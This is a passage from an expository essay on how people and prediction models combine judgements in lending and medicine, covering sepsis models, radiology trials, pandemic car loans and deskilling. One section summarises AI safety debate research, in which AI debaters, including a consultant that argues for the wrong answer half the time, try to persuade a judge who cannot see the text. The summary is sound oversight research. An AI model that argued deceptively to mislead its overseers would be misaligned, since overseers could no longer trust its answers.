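The radiologists and CheXpert looked at the same image, so their information probably overlapped a lot. A loan officer's information probably overlaps less with the model's after interviewing an applicant, because most of what the officer learned in the interview is not in the model's data.

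Two pieces of evidence that overlap little can be much more informative together than separately. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients and doctors treat it when the risk is above 30%. If the doctor's examination and the model's evidence each multiply the odds of disease by 10, either one alone raises the risk to only 9%, which is too low to change the treatment. If the two are independent, together they raise it to 50%.

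The theory implies that if a model keeps improving and people do not get better at using it, the model should eventually decide alone in all three situations. However, Amin and colleagues assume that the model draws on a fixed pool of sources, which keeps the overlap roughly constant as it improves. Connecting an image model to patients' records would give it new sources and increase the overlap for a radiologist who already reads those records. The model could then become both more accurate and less suitable as an aid.

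People often don't know how accurate a model is on their kind of case, which also makes its predictions harder to use, even for someone who reasons perfectly. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) studies a person who makes a numerical forecast and can adjust it after seeing a model's. If the person knows how the model's predictions relate to the truth, any new information in them is useful. Otherwise, the person may want a rule for adjusting their forecast that is sure to help at every level of model accuracy they consider possible.

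Such a rule exists if the model has some minimum accuracy and its errors are negatively correlated with the person's, so that one tends to be too high when the other is too low. If the errors are positively correlated, the rule exists only if

γ < δ × (share of the variance in the person's forecasts that is error).

Here γ is the largest covariance between the two sets of errors that the person considers possible, and δ is the smallest covariance between the model's predictions and the truth. If only the model's accuracy is uncertain, some algebra turns the condition into

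Cov(model, person) < δ.

A person can therefore be certain that adjusting their forecasts towards the model's predictions will help only if they are sure the predictions covary more with the truth than with those forecasts. Suppose the predictions' covariance with the person's forecasts is 0.35, and the person thinks the predictions' covariance with the truth is between 0.3 and 0.6. An adjustment towards the model would probably help, but no adjustment is certain to help.

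Checking whether a model agrees with an expert is easier than finding out whether it is right. A lender can compare the model's scores with a loan officer's in an afternoon, but it has to wait years to see which borrowers repay. A lender with thousands of completed loans knows more about its model than Byun and Wilder's forecaster does, but some of that knowledge goes out of date when the lender replaces the model.

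Byun and Wilder also found that people's and language models' errors on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Asking the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not reliably remove it. These tasks are quite different from lending and diagnosis, where the expert may have private information that makes the errors less correlated.

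### Older experiments and the 2024 meta-analysis

In Hemmer and colleagues' house-price experiment, participants who saw photographs that the model lacked adjusted its estimates and did better than the model alone. The photographs were separate from the model's data, so participants had little evidence they could count twice. It is also fairly easy to tell whether a house looks better or worse than its listed features suggest.

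A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. People with a model's help generally did better than people without it, but on average they did worse than either the people or the model alone, whichever was better. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the model, and to fall short of it when the model was more accurate.

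The second finding suggests that adding a person to a better-informed model usually makes the results worse. But participants in many of these experiments had no private information and little training, so the average result may not apply to a doctor who has examined the patient. The experiments also measured accuracy against a fixed standard, which leaves out anything people contribute through judgement.

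The best-known early trial of doctors with a language model, by Goh and colleagues (2024), also found that the model did better alone. Fifty doctors worked through written cases with their usual reference sources, and half of them could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The doctors with GPT-4 had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 74% for the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

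The doctors and the model had the same facts in each written case, so the trial tested how well they processed information. It also compared two ways of using GPT-4. The researchers gave it the whole case with carefully written instructions, whereas the doctors chose what to ask. Some of the gap may therefore have arisen because of how the doctors used the tool rather than because they refused to believe its answers.

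### Newer trials with doctors

Later trials have found larger benefits. In a trial published in 2025, Goh and colleagues gave 92 doctors written cases about how to manage a patient's care, such as whether to start a treatment or order another test. Doctors with GPT-4 spent about two minutes longer on each case and scored 6.5 percentage points higher than those without it. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that they added anything to what the model could do by itself.

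Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested doctors in Pakistan who had first taken a course on using AI. Doctors who used GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, scored about 71% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with about 43% for doctors who used only conventional resources. The model alone scored about 11 points higher than the doctors who used it. But those doctors did better than the model in about three cases out of ten, so choosing the better answer in each case would have produced a higher score than either achieved.

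Training may explain some of the improvement over the 2024 trial, but the doctors, cases and models were different too. These trials also used written cases, so doctors couldn't notice that a patient looked frightened or ask a question that the summary didn't answer. The trials therefore show little about how well doctors use information that the model doesn't have.

*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, a 2025 study by Zöller and colleagues, found that groups combining doctors and language models made more accurate diagnoses than groups of only doctors or only models. The researchers took more than 2,000 written cases that doctors had already diagnosed independently, added diagnoses from several models, and combined all the answers with a weighted vote. The mixed groups did better largely because doctors and models made different mistakes, and doctors often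 had the right diagnosis when the models missed it.

In that study, a formula combined the doctors' answers with the model output, so no doctor had to decide how much to trust a model. The doctors also answered before seeing any model's output, so it could not influence them. A lender could similarly record the officer's risk rating before showing the model's score, then combine the two with weights learned from past loans. But officers who know a formula will adjust their ratings may exaggerate them, and the formula would need outcomes for applicants the lender refused.

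Evidence from routine practice is harder to interpret. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) tracked over 100,000 cases in which radiologists could use a model to diagnose pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung. When a radiologist overrode the model to diagnose an embolism and the patient had another scan within 30 days, the radiologist and the model agreed in 54% of the later scans that there was no embolism. Some of the original diagnoses were probably wrong, but treatment may have cleared the embolism in other patients, and patients who have a second scan are not typical.

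### Dividing the cases between people and the model

If people combine information badly, a hospital or lender can avoid asking them to. Agarwal and colleagues used their radiology results to work out the best way to assign each patient to the model, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the model's prediction, given accuracy and the cost of radiologists' time. If the radiologists had combined information correctly, the best policy would have been to automate the cases in which the model was confident and show radiologists its predictions in the rest. With the actual radiologists, it was better to assign most patients either to the model or to a radiologist who did not see its prediction.

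One of the researchers, Pranav Rajpurkar, has since called for a clear separation of the roles of AI systems and radiologists in practice. He made the argument in an editorial with the cardiologist Eric Topol, which the Radiological Society of North America reported on (RSNA, 2025).

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) develops a simpler method for deciding which cases to hand over and tests it in an online experiment. Ordinary people judged whether factual statements were true, sometimes with a model's estimate of the probability that they were.

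The method depends on a single curve, V(x), the probability that a person answers correctly after seeing a prediction of x. If the model's probabilities are accurate, automating a case gives the right answer with probability x or 1 − x, whichever is larger. The designer should therefore automate a case whenever that probability is higher than V(x).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the model gives a statement a 97% chance of being true and people who see this figure are right 90% of the time. It is then better to automate the case. If the model's figure is 55% and people are right 72% of the time, a person should decide. The designer can use past decisions to estimate how often people are right at each model figure, without knowing why they make mistakes.

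The researchers first estimated the curve, then tried out five policies in a second experiment:

| Who decides | What people see | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model when confident, people otherwise | The full prediction | Most accurate |
| The model when confident, people otherwise | No prediction | About as accurate |
| People always | The full prediction | Most accurate without automation |
| People always | One of three signals, like a traffic light | About as accurate as the full prediction |
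| People always | No prediction | Clearly less accurate |

The curve predicted the accuracy of all five policies to within 1.6 percentage points. Most of the best policy's benefit came from automating the confident cases, and showing people the predictions in the uncertain cases added almost nothing. But if the rules require a person to make every decision, this experiment suggests the person should see the prediction.

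People made less effort when the model was confident, though this had little effect on their accuracy. Like the radiologists, they also gave its predictions too little weight relative to their own impressions, but the researchers traced this to a different cause. The participants responded about correctly to the model and were overconfident about their own knowledge, so assuring people that the model is reliable would do little to correct the problem.

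The method may not work as well for radiologists. It assumes that V(x) stays the same when the designer changes how much information people receive about the prediction. Amin and colleagues note that this assumption usually fails when people and the model rely on overlapping evidence. The experiment also weighted both kinds of error equally, so a lender that loses more from a default than from a wrongful refusal would have to adjust the method.

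Dividing cases by risk has worked in breast cancer screening. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial assigned more than 100,000 women either to this procedure or to one in which a model's risk score determined whether one or two radiologists read the scan. With the model, radiologists did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. Results published in 2026 showed that cancers diagnosed between screenings were no more common with the model. The model also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, so the trial does not show how much of the benefit came from dividing the cases.

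The Danish antibiotic rule also left patients in the middle range of risk to doctors. All such rules send people the cases in which the model is unsure, but those are not always the cases in which people have something to add. A credit model might, for example, confidently refuse the Zhejiang client who was the plaintiff in a lawsuit. Staff who see only difficult cases may also lose practice on ordinary ones.

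### Using disagreement and showing facts

Another approach keeps the person and the model on the same case but changes how they work together. In *1 + 1 > 2? Information, Humans, and Machines*, Tian Lu and Yingjie Zhang tested this with a field experiment at a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information loan reviewers had about applicants and whether the model's recommendations came with explanations. Reviewers added most when they had both extensive information and an explanation. Disagreeing with the model could then prompt them to reconsider the application.

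This result fits the idea that a reviewer needs to know where a recommendation came from. If the reviewer knows only that the model disagrees, they can tell that one of them is wrong but not which. If falling sales are part of the explanation, the reviewer can check whether their own judgment already accounts for them and whether the applicant has since found a new customer. The experiment concerned one company's small loans, and reviewers will need enough time if they must examine a large file and an explanation for every applicant.

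Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, propose an algorithm that examines everything on record about a case and shows the person a few selected facts instead of a score. The facts can differ from case to case, so a loan officer might see a lawsuit for one applicant and a sudden fall in sales for another. Because the algorithm only selects existing facts, the officer can check them and add information that only the officer has.

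Showing the facts behind a score could also reduce correlation neglect. A loan officer who sees only a high risk score can't tell whether it already reflects the lawsuit on file. If the algorithm shows the lawsuit, the officer knows not to count it twice, and may know something about the lawsuit that changes its meaning.

But the selection can mislead people. Guo and Spiess distinguish a *sophisticated* reader, who considers why the algorithm selected those facts, from a *naive* one, who takes them at face value. Suppose an algorithm shows an applicant's savings only when they are unusually low. When the savings are left out, a sophisticated loan officer infers they are probably not a problem, while a naive officer assumes they are average for someone like the applicant. A selection designed for sophisticated readers can work very badly for naive ones, and the best selection of this kind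 can be too complex to compute. Guo and Spiess therefore recommend designing for naive readers.

A simulation tested the idea using data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul. Choosing up to ten facts separately for each home reduced the simulated reader's loss by more than half compared with always showing the same facts. It also did better than showing all 43 available facts other than the price, because a true fact can still mislead a reader. For example, an old house usually costs less, but age may be a poor guide to the value of one that has just been renovated.

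The readers in the simulation were all simulated. They knew how the features of homes usually go together and calculated correctly from the facts they saw. But the loan officers Liu studied reacted too strongly to striking figures, and an algorithm that selects surprising facts could make that mistake more common.

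## Whether a reviewer who knows less can tell when the model is wrong

A reviewer who is unlikely to predict better than the model can still notice that something has gone wrong, even without knowing the right answer. Many reviewers are in this position because they have no private information to compare with the model's prediction. A bank employee who checks automatic approvals may see only part of the file that the model processed, and a nurse who receives an alert may have no time to open the patient's record. But noticing a problem may take only one fact about the record, the model or the outside world.

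### Four kinds of error

| What went wrong | Example | What the reviewer needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong entry in the record | A typing error multiplies an applicant's income by ten | What a plausible entry looks like, and whom to ask |
| A case unlike the training data | A patient has a disease that no one in the training data had | Which cases the model learned from, and where it is weak |
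| A change in the world | A lockdown closes the restaurants where many applicants work | Current events, and which of the model's patterns they upset |
| A poorly chosen target | A model predicts the cost of care, but the hospital wants to find its sickest patients | What the model predicts, and what the decision is for |

A reviewer has the best chance of telling that the model is wrong when the error comes from a wrong entry in the data. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) describes how US car lenders handle such entries. An automated system approves some applications, rejects others and passes the rest to a credit analyst, for example because an applicant's Social Security number does not match the address. The analyst cannot see everything behind the system's recommendation, but can contact the dealer to find out which entry is right. Analysts may also question an income that looks too high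 for the applicant's job.

The analyst can query an application without judging whether the borrower will repay. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 of 10,000 applications contain a serious error. The analyst queries 60 of them, plus 198 (2%) of the 9,900 sound applications. Only 60 of the 258 queries, or 23%, find an error. Refusing all 258 applicants would be unfair to most of them, but a phone call about each would correct 60 records and only briefly delay the other applicants.

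A case unlike the training data is harder to recognise, because the model's score for it looks like any other. Sometimes the developer knows when the model is unreliable. Epic, the hospital records company, sells a model that predicts sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can damage the organs. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) report that the model's scores are unreliable in the first hour of a visit if the patient's blood count is not yet available. A nurse who knows this can give such a score less weight, even with no more information about the patient than the model has. But software could apply the same rule, so the nurse's knowledge matters most for weaknesses that nobody has written down.

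Changes in the world and badly chosen targets affect many cases at once, and each case can look normal. A car loan application from a waiter with a steady job and a good credit score would have looked normal in early March 2020, shortly before the pandemic closed many restaurants.

### Car loans before and after the pandemic

Khoei used the pandemic to compare automatic and manual underwriting at two lenders, the finance arms of Nissan and Volkswagen.

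Lenders tend to give their staff the harder applications, so simply comparing default rates on staff and automatic approvals would be unfair to the staff. Khoei looked for credit scores at which the share of automatic approvals jumped, and found them at 720 for Nissan and at 660 and 700 for Volkswagen. A borrower who scores 721 is much like one who scores 719, but before the pandemic, crossing a cut-off made automatic approval about 8 percentage points more likely. If nothing else changes at the cut-off, any jump in defaults there should come from how the loans were underwritten. Khoei applied this reasoning to about 180,000 new-car loans to borrowers within 20 points of a cut-off.

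She found no significant difference in defaults between the two methods before the pandemic. The table shows how much worse automatically underwritten loans then performed than manually underwritten ones.

| Time since the loan began | Additional defaults on automatic loans | Average default rate in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.6 points | 0.3% |
| 24 months | 9.1 points | 1.4% |
| 36 months | 14.3 points | 2.7% |

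The additional defaults can exceed the average because they apply only to the small share of borrowers whose underwriting depended on which side of the cut-off they fell. The 12-month result is only marginally significant.

Khoei believes the underwriters were reacting to the news. Government payments and payment holidays had pushed up credit scores, so a score of 720 was less reassuring than before, and layoffs were likely in some industries. An underwriter could allow for this immediately, while a lender needed new repayment data to retrain its model. Relative to automatic loans, manual loans became smaller and covered less of the car's value, which fits her account. She also writes that they had shorter terms, but that estimate is not statistically significant. The difference in defaults narrowed when she added a third year of loans, as one would expect if lenders had updated their models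 by then.

Nobody recorded what the underwriters knew or why they changed the terms, so this part of the account is an inference. The size of some estimates is also hard to believe. For example, they imply that the loan-to-value ratio rose by 57 percentage points on automatic loans relative to manual ones, when the average ratio in the sample was 102%.

Khoei's averages suggest another possible explanation for the defaults. Among loans made before the pandemic, 2.5% of those below the cut-offs defaulted within 24 months, compared with 1.8% of those above. Some gap is normal, because people with lower scores are riskier. But the average for all the loans, including later ones, is only 1.4%, so the later loans must have defaulted much less often, at roughly 0.6%. When defaults are that rare, any gap between the two groups is likely to be small.

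Suppose the gap shrank from 0.7 to 0.2 points. Borrowers above the cut-offs would then seem to have become worse by 0.5 points relative to those below, even if both methods of underwriting worked as well as ever. Crossing a cut-off after the pandemic began changed the chance of automatic underwriting by about 5.6 points. Attributing the whole 0.5 points to that change gives

0.5 / 0.056 ≈ 9 points,

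which is almost exactly Khoei's estimate for 24 months. Her equations adjust for credit scores but assume that scores have the same relation to defaults in both periods, so they may not remove this effect. The calculation uses rounded averages and leaves out her other adjustments. It does not prove her wrong, but a general fall in defaults could produce a result much like hers.

Khoei also compared whole companies, using about 4.5 million loans. After the pandemic began, the share of loans that defaulted within 36 months rose by 2.6 percentage points at fully automated lenders relative to lenders that also used people. The relative increase was largest among borrowers with low credit scores. But the mixed lenders had a higher default rate before the pandemic, at 8.3% compared with 2.2% for the automated lenders. A general fall in defaults could therefore have lowered the mixed lenders' rate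 by more percentage points, which would also make the automated lenders look worse by comparison.

Her explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is much weaker than that from the randomised car-loan experiment, which favoured the model in calmer times. Even if she is right, the underwriters' advantage came from knowing about layoffs and payment holidays, which affected whole groups of applicants. A manager could have acted on the same news by lowering the loan-to-value limit for automatic approvals, without reviewing individual applications.

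### Online lenders in March 2020

*Models behaving badly* (Ben-David, Johnson and Stulz, 2025) studies an online platform that connects small US businesses with lenders. These lenders apply statistical models to recorded data to make decisions, and do not collect soft information over a long relationship as banks often do. In March 2020 applications more than doubled and applicants' credit quality improved. But late in the month the number of loan offers fell to less than a tenth of its peak, and many lenders left the platform. The terms of the offers that lenders still made hardly depended on how badly the pandemic had hit the applicant's business.

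Ben-David and colleagues conclude that the lenders kept using their existing models until they realised the models no longer worked, and then stopped lending. On this reading, the people in charge did not need private information about any applicant to notice the problem. But a lender who knows that a model has become unreliable cannot tell from that alone which applicants to refuse. The lenders could do little except stop, so sound businesses lost access to credit along with the rest.

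An earlier draft of the same paper, *Why Did Small Business FinTech Lending Dry Up During the COVID-19 Crisis?* (2021), put more weight on a different explanation, that the lenders had run out of money. These lenders fund their loans by borrowing or by selling the loans to investors, and both become difficult when existing loans lose value. Lenders that specialised in risky borrowers tended to stop first, while more cautious lenders kept making offers to applicants the others turned down. If lenders had stopped mainly because they were worried about particular applicants, the less cautious lenders should have remained more willing than the cautious ones to make those applicants an offer.

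Both explanations may be partly true. But if money was the main problem, the shutdown is poor evidence that anyone had noticed a fault in the models. This objection applies less to the finding about loan terms, which suggests that the models did not adjust to the pandemic on their own.

### A sepsis model in hundreds of hospitals

A clinical model can perform badly for years before anyone finds out. Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. In 2021, Andrew Wong and colleagues published a test of the model on about 38,000 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Its AUC was 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients.

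A doctor who received these alerts would have seen some false alarms and some missed patients, as with any warning system. Nobody could work out from a few patients that the model missed two cases in three. Performance also varied greatly between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83 in outside tests of the first model.

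One likely reason for the poor results is that the model used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the model's alerts partly reflected suspicions doctors already had. A doctor who did not know about this input might have treated an alert as independent evidence, an error called correlation neglect, but one who knew could have discounted an alert that came just after an order.

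In 2022, Epic released a second version that leaves out this input and that each hospital can adjust using data from its own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 visits to four health systems, and it did better than the first version at all four. The table shows its performance when each hospital sets the alert level to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUC | Score that triggers an alert | Share of flagged patients who developed sepsis |
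|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A score of 20 would therefore be a warning at Michigan and fairly ordinary at the other three. A nurse who moves between hospitals needs to know this to interpret the score, and it isn't in any patient's record.

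The model updates its score every 15 minutes, so one patient can cause many alerts. Staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each one that correctly predicted sepsis within the next 12 hours. A nurse who dismissed every alert without reading it would be right at least 95% of the time, but would miss every case the model found. Hospitals can silence repeated alerts to reduce the workload, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

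These figures may overstate the model's performance. The researchers counted sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a laboratory culture, so patients whose sepsis the doctors never suspected are not counted as missed cases. An alert may also prompt a doctor to place those orders, which makes the patient more likely to count as a success for the model. Wong and colleagues found no rise in recorded sepsis after the hospitals introduced the second version, so this effect is less of a concern. They did not test whether the model saves lives. In August 2025, Epic reported that 731 hospitals used the second version and that more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

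### Whether explanations help reviewers reject wrong advice

Hospitals could show reviewers why a model made a recommendation, for example by marking the part of a scan that influenced it most. *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 45 studies of health professionals using AI advice. Thirteen measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

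In three studies, explanations of a model's advice made clinicians more likely to accept the advice when it was wrong. In two others, clinicians trusted the model less after seeing its explanation for a wrong answer, which is what a hospital would want. Explanations of a particular decision worked better than general descriptions of the model, but the studies differed so much that it is hard to say when an explanation will help.

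Whether a reviewer can spot an error probably depends on the kind of error. If an explanation shows that a loan was refused because of a missed payment, a loan officer can check whether the payment was late. An explanation can also reveal that a model for reading scans has reacted to a label on the film. But if the world has changed since the model was trained, the explanation may list the same sensible factors as before. And if a model predicts the cost of care, an explanation could correctly attribute a patient's low score to few hospital visits, which would reassure a reviewer who does not realise that cost is the wrong target.

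Expertise gives some protection against wrong advice. Jackson and colleagues found two studies in which experts were less likely than novices to follow it. Clinicians with little confidence in their own answer were more likely to switch to the model's. An expert who reads scans well can reach an answer independently and compare it with the model's, even without private information about the patient, while a reviewer who cannot read the scan has to rely on the model's explanation.

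### Debate in front of a judge who cannot read the text

AI safety researchers have studied an extreme version of this problem, in which the reviewer cannot see the evidence at all. Two AI systems read a long story and argue for different answers to a question about it. A judge who has not read the story then picks one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), is the best-known experiment of this kind. The debaters could quote the story, and a program showed the judge which quotations were genuine. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Language models acting as judges improved from 48% to 76%. Judges also became more accurate when the researchers selected more persuasive debaters, which suggests that it was easier to argue well for the correct answer.

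Judges who know less seem to do better when they hear two sides argue. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues used people as debaters and compared debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested weaker language models as judges of stronger ones. Debate did better than consultancy on all their tasks. It also did better than letting the judge answer alone when only the debaters could read the text, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information.

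A good debate may help judges largely by quoting the important facts to them. In a 2022 experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues, reading a human-written argument for each answer did not make judges more accurate, but reading selected passages from the text did.

Debate would be harder in lending and medicine than on questions about a story, where the text contains the answer. A loan applicant's file doesn't settle whether they will repay. Debaters could cite true facts on both sides, such as a steady income and a recent missed payment, and the judge would still have to decide how much weight to give each. Debaters who read the same file would also have the same errors in front of them, though they could point out an entry that looks odd. A debate about whether the model predicts the right outcome for the decision might be useful even to a judge who knows little about the applicant.

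### Whether relying on a model erodes the skill to check it

A reviewer's independent answer is useful only while the reviewer can still produce one. Researchers can test whether this skill declines by studying colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and an AI system can mark possible growths on the screen. They can measure how many growths doctors find when the system is off.

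*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 1,443 examinations that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres did without AI. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI system, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of examinations. In the three months after, the rate was 22.4% in the examinations they did without AI.

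This could mean that the doctors had come to depend on the system. But nobody assigned patients or doctors at random, and the two periods may have differed in other ways. For example, if the centres tended to use AI for higher-risk patients, the remaining patients would have had fewer adenomas to find. The review also mentions seasonal variation and changes over time as possible explanations.

A later trial in Norway did not find the same decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors before, during and after their use of an AI system. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

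| | Before | With AI | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The system helped the inexperienced doctors while it was on. After adjusting for differences between patients, Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting gain or loss in either group. The trial followed the same doctors throughout, which makes it stronger than the Polish study in one respect, but it is too small to be conclusive. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of about 5 points, nearly as large as the fall in the Polish study. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

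AI might help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reported that doctors who trained with an AI system did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors.

All three studies measured how well doctors find growths by themselves. A reviewer also has to reject wrong marks on the screen and notice growths the system has missed. Doctors could lose the habit of checking for these errors while keeping their eyesight and technique. A hospital could test for this by occasionally showing staff recorded cases in which the system is known to be wrong.

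### Monitoring many cases

Some errors are almost invisible in a single case but obvious across many. Suppose a model gives restaurant workers a 5% risk of default, and a change in the economy has raised the true risk to 10%. An officer who reviews one application cannot see the difference, and even a default would prove little. A monitor who follows 400 such loans expects 20 defaults if the model is right. The standard deviation is

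√(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4.4,

so 40 defaults would be more than four standard deviations too many. (This assumes that the defaults are independent. The closure of one large employer could cause many at once, so a monitor should look for a common cause before blaming the model.)

The monitor may know less about each borrower than both the model and a loan officer who has met them. But the monitor knows what happened after the model made its predictions, which the model's training data could not include. This information can justify overriding the model for a group of borrowers, which no reviewer could have justified from a single file. For example, the lender might lower its limit for restaurant workers or send their applications to an officer who can ask about their jobs.

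Monitoring can also show that a model's overall accuracy is misleading. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, ran Epic's second sepsis model on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals without showing doctors the scores. Its AUC was 0.89 overall, but only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department. Most visits ended with the patient going home, and hardly any of those patients had sepsis, so ranking all patients by risk was probably easier than ranking only the admitted ones, which is what doctors on the wards need.

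Because the model ran silently, its scores could not influence what doctors did and so create cases that seemed to confirm the scores. The researchers could also check whether the model predicted sepsis before doctors suspected it. When they counted only predictions made before a doctor ordered a lactate test, which doctors often use when they suspect sepsis, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. It did not fall when the cutoff was the first order for antibiotics or blood cultures.

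A monitor has to decide what counts as an error, and that choice can change the result. Dutta and colleagues tested the model against three established definitions of sepsis. Its AUC was 0.89 for the definition common in research, which it had learned to predict and which 5,832 patients met. The AUC was 0.94 for a definition based on US rules for reporting hospital quality, which 2,366 patients met, and 0.85 for one designed for public health statistics, which 3,881 met. Comparing definitions can reveal that a model's target was poorly chosen, which a nurse who responds to one alert at a time is unlikely to notice.

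Small groups can produce alarming figures by chance. Among 1,397 patients admitted from obstetrics, the model's AUC was 0.04 by the public health definition, which would mean it ranked patients almost exactly backwards. But that figure depended on a single patient with sepsis. A monitor who checks dozens of groups will find some that look bad in any month, and needs enough cases or a second period of data before acting.

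Dutta and colleagues also calculated the model's accuracy for each week from March to August 2024 and found no decline. Sepsis develops within hours or days, so a hospital can run this check almost continuously. A lender has to wait much longer for outcomes, as the randomised car-loan experiment showed. Because of selective labels, it also cannot see whether the model is refusing good borrowers. To find out, it could approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the model would narrowly refuse, though this would lead to some additional defaults.

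Someone monitoring the model can respond faster by also following changes in policy. When American lenders offered payment holidays in 2020, some borrowers could stop paying without damaging their credit scores. Anyone who knew this had a reason to distrust high scores months before the first default. The lender could have asked applicants with a payment holiday on their file about their income, and let the model keep deciding the other applications.
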